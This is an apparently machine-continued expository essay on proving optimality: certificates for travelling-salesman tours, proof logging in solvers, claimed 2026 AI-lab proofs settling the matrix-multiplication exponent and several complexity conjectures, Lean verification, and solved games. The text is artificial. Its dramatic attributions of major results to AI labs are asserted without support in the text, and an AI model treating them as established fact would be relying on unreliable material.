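4. It goes through the tree, where each split covers all the tours in the case above it, and confirms that the bound in every final case is higher than 142,382,640. All lengths are whole numbers, so no tour is shorter than 142,382,641.

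The checker spends nearly all its time confirming the rules. It recognizes 17,135 of the 18,312 as members of families that mathematicians have already proved valid, such as subtour and comb rules. Concorde derived the other 1,177 itself, and they match no known family. Each of these rules concerns certain groups of cities, and cities that belong to exactly the same groups are interchangeable, so the checker can keep one city of each type and solve a much smaller problem. It did this for 826 of these rules and confirmed the rest using stored proofs or comparison with other rules. Solving the small problems took 568.5 hours, and everything else took about 26 minutes.

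So checking took 24 days on one processor, about 1/2,000 of the time solving took. The checker contains no linear programming software, but it starts from prices that such software produced. Because the software rounds its numbers, these prices may slightly violate the constraints of the dual problem. The checker corrects them, which lowers the bound a little, and then calculates without rounding. As with the diet, the bound is valid even if the prices are badly chosen, though it may be weak.

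Someone who runs the checker doesn't have to trust LKH, Concorde or the people who ran them. They still have to trust the checker's code, the compiler, the processor and the published theorems about the standard families of rules, and to trust that the data describe the intended problem. Applegate and colleagues expected the code to need a "modest amount of human checking", which is fair for a programmer, but anyone who can't read C has to rely on someone who can.

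An optimality certificate doesn't verify that the model matches the actual streets. The Korean tour is optimal to the second, but only for OSRM's estimated walking times, whose errors are surely much larger than a second. The table has one time for each pair of bars, so it treats walking uphill as taking as long as walking downhill. If the police database includes a bar that has closed, the optimal tour still goes there. The team's main purpose was to develop and test general optimization methods, and for that the estimates are good enough.

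### Why some tours may have no short proof

Producing a shorter tour proves that a given tour is not the shortest. Fortnow's *Is Traveling Salesman NP-Complete?* (2014) notes that anyone can check such a proof by confirming that the new route is a tour and adding up its distances. The question "is this tour the shortest?" therefore has short certificates for the answer "no", which puts it in coNP. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz showed that it is also *coNP-complete*, which means that any other question in coNP can be quickly translated into a question about whether some tour is the shortest.

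Their argument starts with a puzzle about n towns, with roads between some of them. We have a route that follows roads and visits every town once, but no road joins its two ends. The puzzle is to decide whether any round trip along the roads visits every town once. They first proved that this puzzle is NP-complete, so knowing a one-way route does not make it easy.

The puzzle becomes a travelling salesman problem if the distance between two towns is 1 when a road joins them and 2 when none does. The known route has n − 1 roads, and closing it adds a link of length 2, which makes a tour of length n + 1. Any shorter tour must have length n, so it uses only roads. The original tour is therefore the shortest exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A quick way to check whether a tour is optimal would also solve the puzzle quickly, and with it every problem in NP.

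The same translation works for certificates. If every shortest tour had a short certificate of being shortest, then every "yes" answer to a question in coNP would also have a short certificate, the one for the matching tour. NP and coNP would then be the same class, just as they would if "no" answers to packing questions always had short certificates. Most theorists doubt that the two classes are the same, so they also doubt that every shortest tour has a short certificate.

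This does not rule out a short proof for a particular tour. The theorem covers all possible sets of distances, including ones built to encode hard puzzles, and a tour of bars along real streets may be much easier to prove optimal. The 85,900-point problem has a proof that fits in 32 megabytes. But one success does not guarantee the next, and theory is little help in predicting it. In practice, a team finds out whether a proof is feasible by trying to produce one.

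### Guarantees that stop short of the optimum

Even an unfinished proof can limit how much longer the best known tour is than the shortest. University of Waterloo's *World TSP* tracks a problem with 1,904,711 places around the world. The best known tour, which Yuichi Nagata found in October 2025, is 7,515,755,912 metres long. Concorde computed a lower bound of 7,512,218,268 metres in 2007, and nobody has reported a better one. Nagata's tour is therefore at most 0.0471%, or about 3,500 km, longer than the shortest.

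A lack of progress is weak evidence of optimality, as the history of this record shows. The best known tour got only 7,604 metres shorter between October 2011 and June 2020, but two new tours cut another 14,628 metres in February 2021. Only the lower bound limits how much further the record could fall.

Partial results can have certificates too. *Local elimination in the traveling salesman problem* (2023) includes them for three unsolved problems with 100,000 or more points. They prove that most links belong to no optimal tour, leaving fewer than 2.5 possible links per point. Others can build on this result without repeating the work.

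Another kind of guarantee holds before any computation. It requires *metric* distances, meaning that a detour through a third place is never shorter than going direct. In the 1970s Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov independently found a fast method that always produces a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. It begins with the shortest set of links that connects all the places. The total length of these links is no more than that of the shortest tour, because removing one link from a tour leaves all the places connected.

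A closed walk can use every link exactly once only if each place has an even number of links. So the method pairs up the places with an odd number and links each pair, keeping the total length of the added links as short as possible. Visiting only these odd places, in the order of the shortest tour, makes a loop no longer than that tour. Every other link of the loop gives one pairing, and the remaining links give another. The shorter pairing is at most half the length of the loop, so the added links total at most half the length of the shortest tour. The walk along all the links is then at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest tour, and skipping places already visited cannot make it longer.

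Nobody improved on this for metric distances in general for 44 years, as Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Break Traveling Salesperson Record* (2020) reported. Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan then lowered the factor by about 10⁻³⁶. *A Sharper Explicit Bound on the Subtour-LP Integrality Gap for Metric TSP* (2026) increases the reduction to about 2 × 10⁻³⁰, which would tighten the bound on the Korean tour by 3 × 10⁻²³ seconds. The results matter because they show that 1.5 is not a natural limit, and the method may do much better than anyone has proved. In *Maximum Entropy is a 10/7-Approximation Algorithm for the TSP*, Jin, Klein and Williamson (2026) see no reason to think that the general analysis is tight, and prove a factor of 10/7, about 1.43, for one special class of problems.

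The four-thirds conjecture, which many researchers suspect is true, states that the shortest tour is never more than 4/3 times the bound from the linear program with subtour rules. In the building with escalators, the ratio was 10/9. The conjecture is open even for distances that count steps in a network. For those distances, *Approximating Graphic TSP by b-Matchings* (Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel, 2026) lowered the guaranteed factor from 1.4 to 89/64, or about 1.391, the first improvement in 14 years.

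These guarantees are far weaker than the results achieved on real maps. A factor of 1.5 would allow a Korean tour of 267 days instead of 178. Guaranteeing a tour within a factor of 123/122 of the best, or about 0.8%, is NP-hard for metric distances, which limits how much the guarantees can improve. LKH came within 0.09% in an hour, with no guarantee. For someone with one particular map, a bound computed for that map is usually much more useful than a guarantee for all maps.

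Access to data can also limit an agent. *Metric TSP in Sublinear Time* (Azarmehr and Behnezhad, 2026) shows how to estimate the length of the shortest tour to within a factor slightly below 2 while looking up a share of the distances that shrinks toward zero as the number of places grows. The paper also cites a proof that estimates beyond a certain accuracy require a number of lookups proportional to the number of pairs of places. An agent that can look up only a small share of the distances may therefore be unable to estimate the optimum well, even with unlimited computing power.

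### Solvers that write down their proofs

Applegate and colleagues built their certificate for a single problem. More general solvers can now write a proof as they work, a practice called *proof logging*. The main competition for programs that solve yes-or-no logic problems has required it for the past decade. Optimization solvers have been slower to adopt it, although Koops, Le Berre and colleagues point out in *Practically Feasible Proof Logging for Pseudo-Boolean Optimization* that even the most mature ones sometimes wrongly report that a solution is optimal.

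Ihalainen, Vandesande and colleagues caught some of these errors in *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025). They tested solvers on 1,786 problems whose variables are all 0 or 1, as in the packing problem. In some set-ups, a fast solver did most of the solving and a slower one had to prove the final answer. The proofs showed that Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, had wrongly reported optimality nine times, on four problems. They also exposed four wrong results from a version of the free solver SCIP that uses exact arithmetic, which prevents rounding errors but evidently not mistakes in the code.

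*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) acknowledges that nobody can currently verify a program as complex as SCIP. But SCIP can write a certificate for a separate, much simpler program to check. One such checker has a machine-checked proof that its code is correct, so users have to trust less than in the 85,900-point case.

Writing the proofs adds little to the running time, but checking them can be slow. In the tests by Ihalainen and colleagues, logging added a median of 10.7% to the running time, while checking took about six times as long as solving. Koops and colleagues report fully verified answers within 20 times the solving time. For the 85,900-point tour, checking took a tiny fraction of the solving time. One likely reason is that Concorde's certificate contains only the rules and cases that the final proof needs, whereas a log records every step the solver took, including those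 that led nowhere.

Competition results give an idea of how many fewer problems solvers settle when they must prove their answers. In the main optimization track of CRIL's *Pseudo-Boolean Competition 2026* (2026), the solver RoundingSat settled 321 of 585 problems without proof logging and 318 with it, and the checker confirmed 317 of those 318 answers. The winning solver settled 369 but supplied no proofs, and the organisers advised caution about results they could not check. In a related track, CRIL's *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026) guarantees only the answers that come with a solution. When a solver reports that no solution exists, the organisers only check whether another solver has found one.

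A single certificate for one case of a mathematical conjecture would have exceeded a terabyte, so *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) divides the problem into 38 parts. The official checker confirmed all 38 certificates in 1,970 seconds, but no checker confirmed that the parts together cover the whole problem, a step that the checker for the 85,900-point tour does include.

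In some fields nobody proves the harder half of the claim, that no better solution exists. Pandey (2026), in *The Refutation Gap*, describes 25 years of work on the smallest circuit for one step of a standard encryption method. The record has fallen from 108 gates to 88, but the only known lower bound is 32, which follows from simple counting. Pandey had also relied on a solver's uncertified output for 121 of his own results about smaller circuits. When he went back to certify them, all 121 proved correct, and checking typically took about twice as long as solving. Four had looked impossible to certify only because his own software had stopped them too early.

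Certificates can also cover changes to a model. Engineers often rewrite a problem to make it easier to solve, and AI agents now do this too. A rewrite that accidentally drops a rule can look like a success, because the new problem is easier and its answer seems better. *RPX* (Bai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that accepts a rewrite only with a proof that any solution to either model can be converted into an equally good or better solution to the other, so both models have the same optimal value. RPX certified AI-written versions of all 240 problems in a standard collection, with a median checking time of 0.3 seconds. It doesn't check the original model, so if that model omits an important rule, RPX will accept a rewrite that omits it too.

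## The fastest way to multiply matrices: proving that no better method exists

A method for solving many problems of the same kind can be optimal, just as a shortest tour is the optimal answer to a single problem. A method is optimal if no other gives the same answers in fewer steps. Proving this, like proving that P and NP differ, means ruling out every possible algorithm. For more than fifty years, researchers found faster ways to multiply matrices without knowing the limit. In November 2026 OpenAI proved what that limit is, at least for methods that use only arithmetic.

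A matrix is a grid of numbers. To find each entry in the product of two matrices, you multiply the numbers in a row of the first by the matching numbers in a column of the second, then add up the results. For two n-by-n matrices, this method takes n multiplications for each of the n² entries, or n³ in all. If the rows of the first matrix are (a, b) and (c, d), and the rows of the second are (e, f) and (g, h), the four entries of the product are ae + bg, af + bh, ce + dg and cf + dh, which take eight multiplications.

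In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

- p₁ = a(f − h)
- p₂ = (a + b)h
- p₃ = (c + d)e
- p₄ = d(g − e)
- p₅ = (a + d)(e + h)
- p₆ = (b − d)(g + h)
- p₇ = (a − c)(e + f)

The four entries are then p₄ + p₅ + p₆ − p₂, p₁ + p₂, p₃ + p₄ and p₁ + p₅ − p₃ − p₇. The second, for example, is af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh, as it should be.

The formulas also work when the letters stand for matrices, so one can apply them to a 4-by-4 matrix cut into four blocks, and again inside each block. That takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Each time n doubles, the number of multiplications grows by a factor of 7 instead of 8, so it grows as n to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.807. For matrices with 1,024 rows, Strassen's method needs 282 million multiplications, compared with 1.07 billion for the textbook method.

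### From 3 to 2.25

The *exponent of matrix multiplication*, written ω, describes how fast the number of operations must grow with the size of the matrices. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) defines ω as the infimum of the powers ρ for which some method multiplies two n × n matrices in at most a constant times n^ρ operations. Methods may approach this limit without reaching it. The records below come mostly from Computational Complexity, the blog by Fortnow and William Gasarch.

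| Date | Who | ω is at most |
|---|---|---|
| | Textbook method | 3 |
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.807 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.376 |
| 2012 | Vassilevska Williams | 2.37287 |
| 2023 | Duan, Wu and Zhou | 2.371866 |
| 2025 | Alman and five others | 2.371339 |
| August 2026 | Google DeepMind and academic partners | 2.371177 |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | 2.25 |

The computer scientist François Le Gall told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the gains since 1987 had been small and extremely hard to get. To set the August record, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, searched for good settings of about 7 million numbers, up from 25,000 for the previous record, and had an AI system improve the search program. Any settings that satisfy the constraints prove an upper bound on ω, so they did not have to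 find the best ones. In the same way, any valid nutrient prices proved a bound on the cost of a diet.

All the records of the previous 40 years used refinements of one technique, the laser method. OpenAI started instead from fast ways to multiply polynomials and lowered the exponent by 0.12, about 25 times as much as all other improvements since 1990 combined. The proof showed that fast methods exist without constructing one. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that the proof gives no matrix size at which such a method would be competitive. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) then gave a proof that constructs the algorithms. OpenAI's bound was for complex numbers, but Doğan and colleagues give a proof for every *field*, meaning any number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

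### A limit on every method

Every figure in the table is an upper bound, which is proved by showing that at least one method needs no more than that many steps. Proving a lower bound requires showing that no method needs fewer. The easy lower bound is n², because a method has to produce n² entries. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that the best lower bounds before November were multiples of n², such as Markus Bläser's 2.5n². A constant factor does not affect the exponent, so ω could still be anything from 2 to 2.25, and many researchers expected 2.

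*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) proved in October that no combination of the ingredients in its version of OpenAI's argument gives an exponent below 9/4. The proof does not rule out a better method based on a different approach.

An *arithmetic circuit* is a fixed sequence of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions that starts from the matrix entries. On 24 November OpenAI proved that any such circuit for multiplying two n-by-n matrices contains at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions and subtractions it uses. Together with the October result, this means that ω is exactly 9/4.

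Maier outlines the 111-page proof, which works by contradiction. A network of small parts, each handling at most three bits, can test whether all the words in a list are different by sorting the list and comparing neighbours. If ω were below 9/4, fast matrix multiplication would make it possible to compress such networks repeatedly, so that tests of many separate lists could share work. But another new theorem sets a minimum size for these networks, however many lists they test at once. Repeated compression would take them below that minimum, so no method can have an exponent below 9/4.

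Unlike Papadimitriou and Steiglitz's argument about tours, this one does not depend on the unproved assumption that P and NP differ, because the consequence it derives contradicts a theorem.

Settling the exponent does not determine the best method for matrices of a particular size. For 1,024 rows, the new lower bound is about 3.0 million multiplications, slightly more than Bläser's bound and about 1/95 of what Strassen's method uses. For matrices with fewer than about 600 rows, Bläser's bound is stronger. For 4-by-4 matrices, the new bound shows only that at least 12 multiplications are necessary. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* mentions that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a method in 2025 that uses 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

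The bound also doesn't cover everything a real computer can do, because it applies to arithmetic circuits, which treat each entry as a single symbol and cannot read its digits. A computer can work out 2 × 4 and 3 × 4 with one multiplication, by multiplying 3,002 by 4 to get 12,008 and reading off 8 and 12, although longer numbers take more work to multiply. *Boolean circuits*, which work on single bits with AND, OR and NOT, allow such tricks. Nobody has proved a lower bound of this kind for them, so ω could still be 2 in that model. Gasarch reports that informed people expect the same limit to hold for Boolean circuits and a proof to take a long time, though his own advice is to wait 35 days.

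Checking a matrix product can be as hard as computing it. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (2026) proves that for real numbers, the two tasks have the same exponent if the checker uses no randomness. A randomized checker with a small chance of error can be much faster.

### When nobody can improve a result

Before 24 November, the main reason to think 2.25 was optimal was that nobody had beaten it, and it was only seven weeks old. When a result has stood for decades, people often infer that it must be the best possible. AI systems settled several of the best-known cases in the autumn of 2026, which provided a good test of that inference.

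On 25 October, Gasarch had posted about when it is plausible that a result is optimal. He judged this by whether the number is "pretty". He found 2.371177 too ugly to be the true exponent but 2.25 pretty enough, and he said he would believe 2.25 was optimal if no one improved on it within 23 days. He was right about the number, but it had never occurred to him that anyone would prove it. He compared this to trisecting an angle with ruler and compass, which people long believed to be impossible, though they had no idea what a proof of that would look like.

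People have also wrongly assumed that a bound was optimal because it was a neat number. The factor of 1.5 for metric tours looked optimal to some until Karlin, Klein and Oveis Gharan lowered it very slightly. Integer multiplication is a more striking case. In 1971 Strassen and Arnold Schönhage conjectured that one can multiply two n-digit binary numbers in about n log n steps, and in 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method that does. In October OpenAI found a faster method, though it had been natural to suppose that none existed. It takes about n(log n)^(1−κ) steps, where κ is 2⁻⁸². Others have since raised κ to 2^−14.38, which is about 1/21,000. For numbers a trillion digits long, that would reduce the number of steps by less than 0.02%, leaving constant factors aside. Zvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, called OpenAI's result probably the most shocking of the release, since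 very few people would have predicted any improvement at all.

Three other beliefs were disproved in the same month. Each was a *hardness conjecture*, a claim that no method does substantially better than a known one. Researchers had used all three to argue that methods for other problems were optimal.

- **3SUM:** given n whole numbers, do any three add up to zero? A clever method takes about n² steps, and the conjecture was that no exponent below 2 is possible. Anthropic found a method with exponent 1.9992.
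- **All-pairs shortest paths:** find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. The conjecture was that no exponent below 3 is possible. Anthropic reached 2.9995 for networks whose distances are whole numbers.
- **The exponential time hypothesis:** given conditions that each involve three of n true-or-false variables, can all of them hold at once? The hypothesis was that every method takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI's method takes 2 to a power that grows more slowly than any multiple of n, roughly n log log n/√(log n).

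The *Unique Games Conjecture*, by contrast, was proved by OpenAI. It concerns equations of the form x − y = b, where only the remainder after division by a fixed number p counts. Aaronson (2026), in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, reports the theorist's summary that when p is large enough, finding an assignment that satisfies 1% of the equations is NP-hard, even if some assignment satisfies 99% of them.

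The conjecture matters because it implies that some simple methods are the best efficient ones unless P equals NP. OpenAI also proved several of these consequences directly (listed in Fortnow 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*). One concerns choosing the fewest points in a network so that every link has a chosen end. A simple method repeatedly picks a link with no chosen end and chooses both its ends. The picked links share no ends, and any solution must contain at least one end of each, so the method never chooses more than twice the minimum. Researchers looked for an efficient method that guarantees a fixed factor below 2 and did not find one. We now know that such a guarantee is NP-hard, so in this case the long failure did point to a real limit.

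Gasarch scored his favourite hardness assumptions at one out of four. That is a poor record, but it doesn't give the odds for conjectures that are still open, because these four are on the list only because someone settled them. OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 problems and reported full or partial results for 372 groups of them. Aaronson notes that P ≠ NP was missing from the October release, "surely not for lack of trying".

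Failure to improve a result is better evidence that large gains are hard to find than that no gain exists. The 3SUM conjecture was false, but on a billion numbers the new exponent saves less than 2%, ignoring constant factors. A prediction, based on decades of failure, that nobody would soon solve 3SUM in much less than n² steps has held so far. Gasarch suggests replacing the old conjecture with a limit of n^1.5, "at least until AI gives" a method just below it. Failure is even weaker evidence that no gain exists when everyone has been refining the same technique, as with the laser method, because it may mostly reflect the limits of that technique.

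In notes written two years earlier, Gasarch gave two reasons for believing P ≠ NP. Many people had tried and failed to solve NP-complete problems efficiently, and, more convincingly to him, an efficient algorithm for any one of those problems would yield one for every problem in NP. 3SUM had only ties to about 15 to 20 other problems. Gasarch had wished for a stronger connection, and in hindsight the lack of one was a reason for caution.

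When a hardness conjecture is disproved, the optimality claims that rest on it lose their proof, but they may still be true. In Fortnow's problem of finding a group of mutual friends, the exponential time hypothesis implied that trying all the groups, which takes about nᵏ steps for k friends among n people, was essentially optimal. Fortnow stresses that this may still be so, but the hypothesis can no longer be used to prove it.

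### No fastest method, and no proof of the shortest program

Some problems have no fastest method. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that this is true of a certain yes-or-no problem. If a program solves it in T(n) steps on input n, another program solves it in fewer than log₂ T(n) steps on all but finitely many inputs. The second program can be improved on by as much, and so on forever.

To build such a problem, we number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and take a fast-growing function h with h(m + 1) = 2^h(m). We then go through the inputs in order. For input n, we find the lowest-numbered program i, up to n, that is not yet crossed off and gives an answer within h(n − i) steps. We make the correct answer the opposite of that program's answer and cross the program off. If there is no such program, the correct answer is "no".

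Every crossed-off program is wrong about some input. So if program i solves the problem, it is never crossed off, and it must therefore take more than h(n − i) steps on all but finitely many inputs. Another program can save time by storing a list of the programs numbered below k that get crossed off, and the input at which each one does. It then needs to simulate only programs from k upwards, for at most h(n − k) steps each. With k = i + 2, its total time on large inputs is below h(n − i − 1), which is the base-2 logarithm of h(n − i). It therefore beats program i by the promised margin, and a program with a longer list beats it in turn.

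The lists are finite, so the faster programs exist, but Blum later proved that no algorithm can turn any given program for a problem into one that is significantly faster on all but finitely many inputs.

Blum's problem is artificial, but matrix multiplication has a much milder version of the same property. Coppersmith and Winograd proved in 1982 that no single set of formulas like Strassen's, applied repeatedly, reaches ω, because another set always does better. A method that changes its formulas as the matrices grow might still need only a constant times n^2.25 steps. Gasarch thinks there is probably a least exponent.

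In the 1970s, Gregory Chaitin found a limit on proofs about the length of programs, rather than their speed. Every possible output has a shortest program that prints it, so there are infinitely many shortest programs. But Chaitin's theorem implies that any formal system (a fixed set of axioms and rules that a computer can apply) that proves nothing false can prove only finitely many programs to be the shortest.

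The proof uses a program that searches all proofs in the system for one showing that no program of 20,000 characters or fewer can print a particular output. If the program finds such a proof, it prints that output. If the program is itself 10,000 characters long, it would then have printed something that, according to the proof, takes a program of more than 20,000 characters. The system proves nothing false, so no such proof exists. The system therefore cannot prove that any program longer than 20,000 characters is the shortest for its output. This leaves only finitely many programs that it could prove shortest, and stronger axioms can raise the limit but not remove it.

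Such limits can apply even when the number of options is finite. The Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a simple computing machine with n states, started on a blank tape, can take before it stops. Only finitely many machines have 230 states, so at least one of those that stop runs longest. Aaronson reports that Elliot Glazer showed in October 2026 that the value of BB(230) cannot be proved from ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics. In 2016, the smallest number of states for which such a result was known was about 8,000.

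These theorems do not show that any ordinary question is out of reach, and the exponent of matrix multiplication was not.

### What a computer can check and what a person must read

Few people can follow 111 pages on networks and matrices, and most people who use a matrix method never will. Lean can help them. It is a programming language for writing mathematical statements together with their proofs, and a fairly small program checks that every step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. The result of the check does not depend on how elegant the proof is, or on who or what wrote it. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to check by reading.

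Someone must still judge whether the formal statement matches the claim. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP are an example. The determinant of a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc, and its *permanent* is ad + bc. For larger matrices, too, the two differ only in the signs of their terms. The determinant is easy to compute for matrices of any size, but in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent is not. Anthropic and OpenAI proved his conjecture.

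Anthropic proved that any circuit of additions and multiplications that computes the permanent of an n-by-n matrix needs at least 2 to the power c(log n)^(4/3) operations, for some positive constant c. Any polynomial nᵏ equals 2 to the power k log n, and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows every multiple of log n, so no polynomial number of operations is enough. The proof passed three independently written checking programs, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, so a bug in one of them is unlikely to have let an error through.

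According to Anthropic's documentation, quoted by NDTV, "No human mathematician has checked the proof." The documentation adds that Lean checks the statements in the formal files, not whether those statements capture everything in the paper. A reader has to confirm that the formal statement defines the permanent correctly, counts the right operations toward "size", and lets circuits reuse intermediate results. If the definition left out reuse, Lean would still accept a correct proof, but the theorem would be weaker because it would cover a more limited kind of computation.

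OpenAI's paper states the matrix multiplication bound for circuits that can divide, while the Lean version covers only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Maier found this difference by reading the formal statement, which is short and defines the circuits, their cost and the exponent. The difference hardly matters for the exponent, since Strassen showed in 1973 that over infinite fields one can remove divisions without changing it. But the Lean proof does not cover the exact figure of n^2.25/2 for circuits with division. The running time proved in Lean for the exponential time hypothesis is also slightly weaker than the one in the paper, though either is enough to refute the hypothesis.

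The work left for a person is much smaller than checking the proof, but it takes different knowledge. Maier could do it without following the argument about compressed networks because he knew what a circuit is and what the exponent means. Someone who knows neither has to trust a person who does. The Lean proof still helps considerably. Kasanmascheff reports that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims the exponent is 2. For circuits without division, his claim contradicts a theorem proved in Lean, so readers don't have to weigh the two sides' reputations.

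Four days after OpenAI's October release, only 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). OpenAI had withdrawn three papers, none of which had a Lean proof. According to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026), Aaronson now presumes that the companies' Lean-backed proofs are correct unless he hears otherwise, which is reasonable for someone who can recognize a suspicious statement.

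Claims about running time are also hard to put into Lean. In Fortnow's example, the clever part of a proof is fairly easy to formalize. The hard part is showing that a computer can carry out a few trivial operations on strings of bits in polynomial time, which he calls "so painfully obviously true" that he had not mentioned it when he first presented the proof. Claims about arithmetic circuits are easier to formalize, because a circuit's size is just its number of operations.

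When Gasarch told his mother about the new results, she asked whether AI could fix her answering machine and then have Lean verify that it works. Someone would first have to define in Lean what it means for an answering machine to work.

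## The best move in checkers and chess

The best move in a checkers or chess position is one that guarantees at least as good a result as any other move, however the opponent replies. Every position where a player can still move has a best move, but the proof of this does not show which move it is.

A smaller game shows how the argument works. Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player facing one or two counters takes them all and wins. A player facing three has to leave one or two, and so loses. With four or five, a player can leave three and win. This pattern repeats, so the player to move loses when the pile is a multiple of three and wins otherwise. With ten counters, the best move is to take one, leaving nine.

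*Backward induction* first labels each final position a win, loss or draw according to the rules of the game. An earlier position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position the opponent loses, a loss if every move leads to a position the opponent wins, and a draw otherwise. If every game must end, every position gets a label, and the best move is one that leads to the best label for the player making it. Chess games must end because the rules impose a draw after 75 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, and a game can contain only finitely many captures and pawn moves.

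Textbooks often credit the method to Ernst Zermelo, who wrote about chess in 1912. According to MacTutor's *Mathematics and Chess*, Zermelo did not use it, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern were the first to do so, in 1953.

The rule about multiples of three works for a pile of any size, so nobody needs a table of labels to play the counter game well. Similarly, the mathematician Aviezri Fraenkel points out that even a moderate game of nim, which is played with several piles, has more possible moves than chess but a very easy winning strategy. The number of moves alone therefore does not explain why chess is hard.

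One can even prove how a game should end without finding any good moves. Claude Shannon, who wrote an early paper on chess programs, suggested a version of chess in which players may pass. In that version, White can always get at least a draw. If Black had a winning strategy, White could pass on the first turn and use that strategy, since the starting position is symmetrical.

### How checkers was solved

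Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, far too many to label one by one. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues nevertheless proved in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. They began in 1989, stopped in 1996 because the problem was still too hard, and resumed in 2001 with faster computers. Computing their tables for endings with up to eight pieces took seven years the first time and a month in 2001.

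The team worked backwards from the end of the game to label every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in all, and compressed the results into 237 gigabytes. They also searched forwards from the start until each line of play reached one of these positions. Captures are compulsory in checkers, so the number of pieces falls quickly.

Black moves first in checkers. The proof that the game is a draw shows that each side can get at least a draw. For Black, it uses one opening move, from square 9 to square 13, and shows that Black gets at least a draw after each of White's seven possible replies. For White, it shows that each of Black's seven opening moves has a reply that gets White at least a draw. Altogether the proof needed results for 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings.

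Each half of the proof needs only one move for one player at each turn, but every legal move for the other. At best, this reduces the search to roughly the square root of the number of lines of play. Even so, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated, under very optimistic assumptions, that a search without the endgame tables would involve about 10²¹ positions. The search with the tables involved about 10¹⁴.

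The stored proof contains only about 10 million positions from the upper part of the search, because storing everything would have taken many tens of terabytes. When a user follows a line to the edge of the stored part, a program searches again for roughly two minutes to connect it to the endgame tables. Repeating these searches for all 10 million positions would take one processor about 38 years, whereas the certificate for the 85,900-point tour takes 24 days to check.

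So anyone who accepts the result without repeating that work relies partly on the team. The team checked its computations for consistency, and other people independently verified some of them. A comparison of the main lines with published human analysis found errors only in the human analysis. The team also argues that a mistake 40 moves into the game would be extremely unlikely to change the final result. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on probability, which checking the tour did not require.

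Schaeffer and colleagues call checkers *weakly solved*, meaning they know the result of perfect play from the starting position and a strategy for achieving it. A *strong* solution would give the result of perfect play from every position. A program that follows their proof never loses, but if its opponent blunders, the proof may not show how to win.

Othello came next, as they had predicted. In 2023 Hiroki Takizawa announced a weak solution of the game, which has about 10²⁸ positions and, like checkers, is a draw with perfect play. Takizawa, quoted in Boing Boing's *Othello solved* (2023), says the proof needed far fewer positions than earlier research had predicted.

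### Perfect chess with seven pieces

Chess has somewhere between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, and nobody has solved it. Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* (2026) reports that the vast majority of games between chess programs end in draws, as do most correspondence games in which players may use computers. This suggests that chess is a draw. Expert players correctly predicted that checkers and Othello were draws, but the proofs still took decades.

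Endgame tables, or *tablebases*, give perfect play for positions with few pieces. To build one, a computer first marks as lost every position in which the player to move is checkmated. It then marks as won every position from which some move leads to a lost position for the opponent, and as lost every position from which all moves lead to a won position for the opponent. It repeats these two steps until it can mark no more, and the remaining positions are draws.

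Chess tables usually also store the distance to the win, which makes them easier to check. If a table lists a position as a win in five moves, one move from it must lead to a position that the opponent loses in four. A table that passes this test everywhere is correct. Without distances, two positions in a loop could each justify the other's label even though the game never reaches checkmate. The checkers tables record only wins, losses and draws, so this test would not be enough to verify them.

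Complete tables currently exist for up to seven pieces, counting both kings. Bojun Guo finished a full seven-piece set in 2018 after five months of computing, according to Lichess' *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. Eight pieces allow about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ positions, nearly a hundred times as many as seven, and Lichess' *Op1* describes full eight-piece tables as "not on the horizon".

Marc Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas brought part of the eight-piece set online in 2025. It covers positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can reach the far end of the board and become another piece until there is a capture, and any capture leaves at most seven pieces, which the older tables cover. Solving these positions therefore doesn't require the rest of the eight-piece set. They make up 1.3% of the total but about half of the eight-piece endings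 in real games.

For one type of chess ending, assuming that pawns always become queens would reduce the number of other endings the computer must solve first from 175 to 8. But a player occasionally needs a knight, rook or bishop instead, so some of the answers would be wrong, and a user could not tell which.

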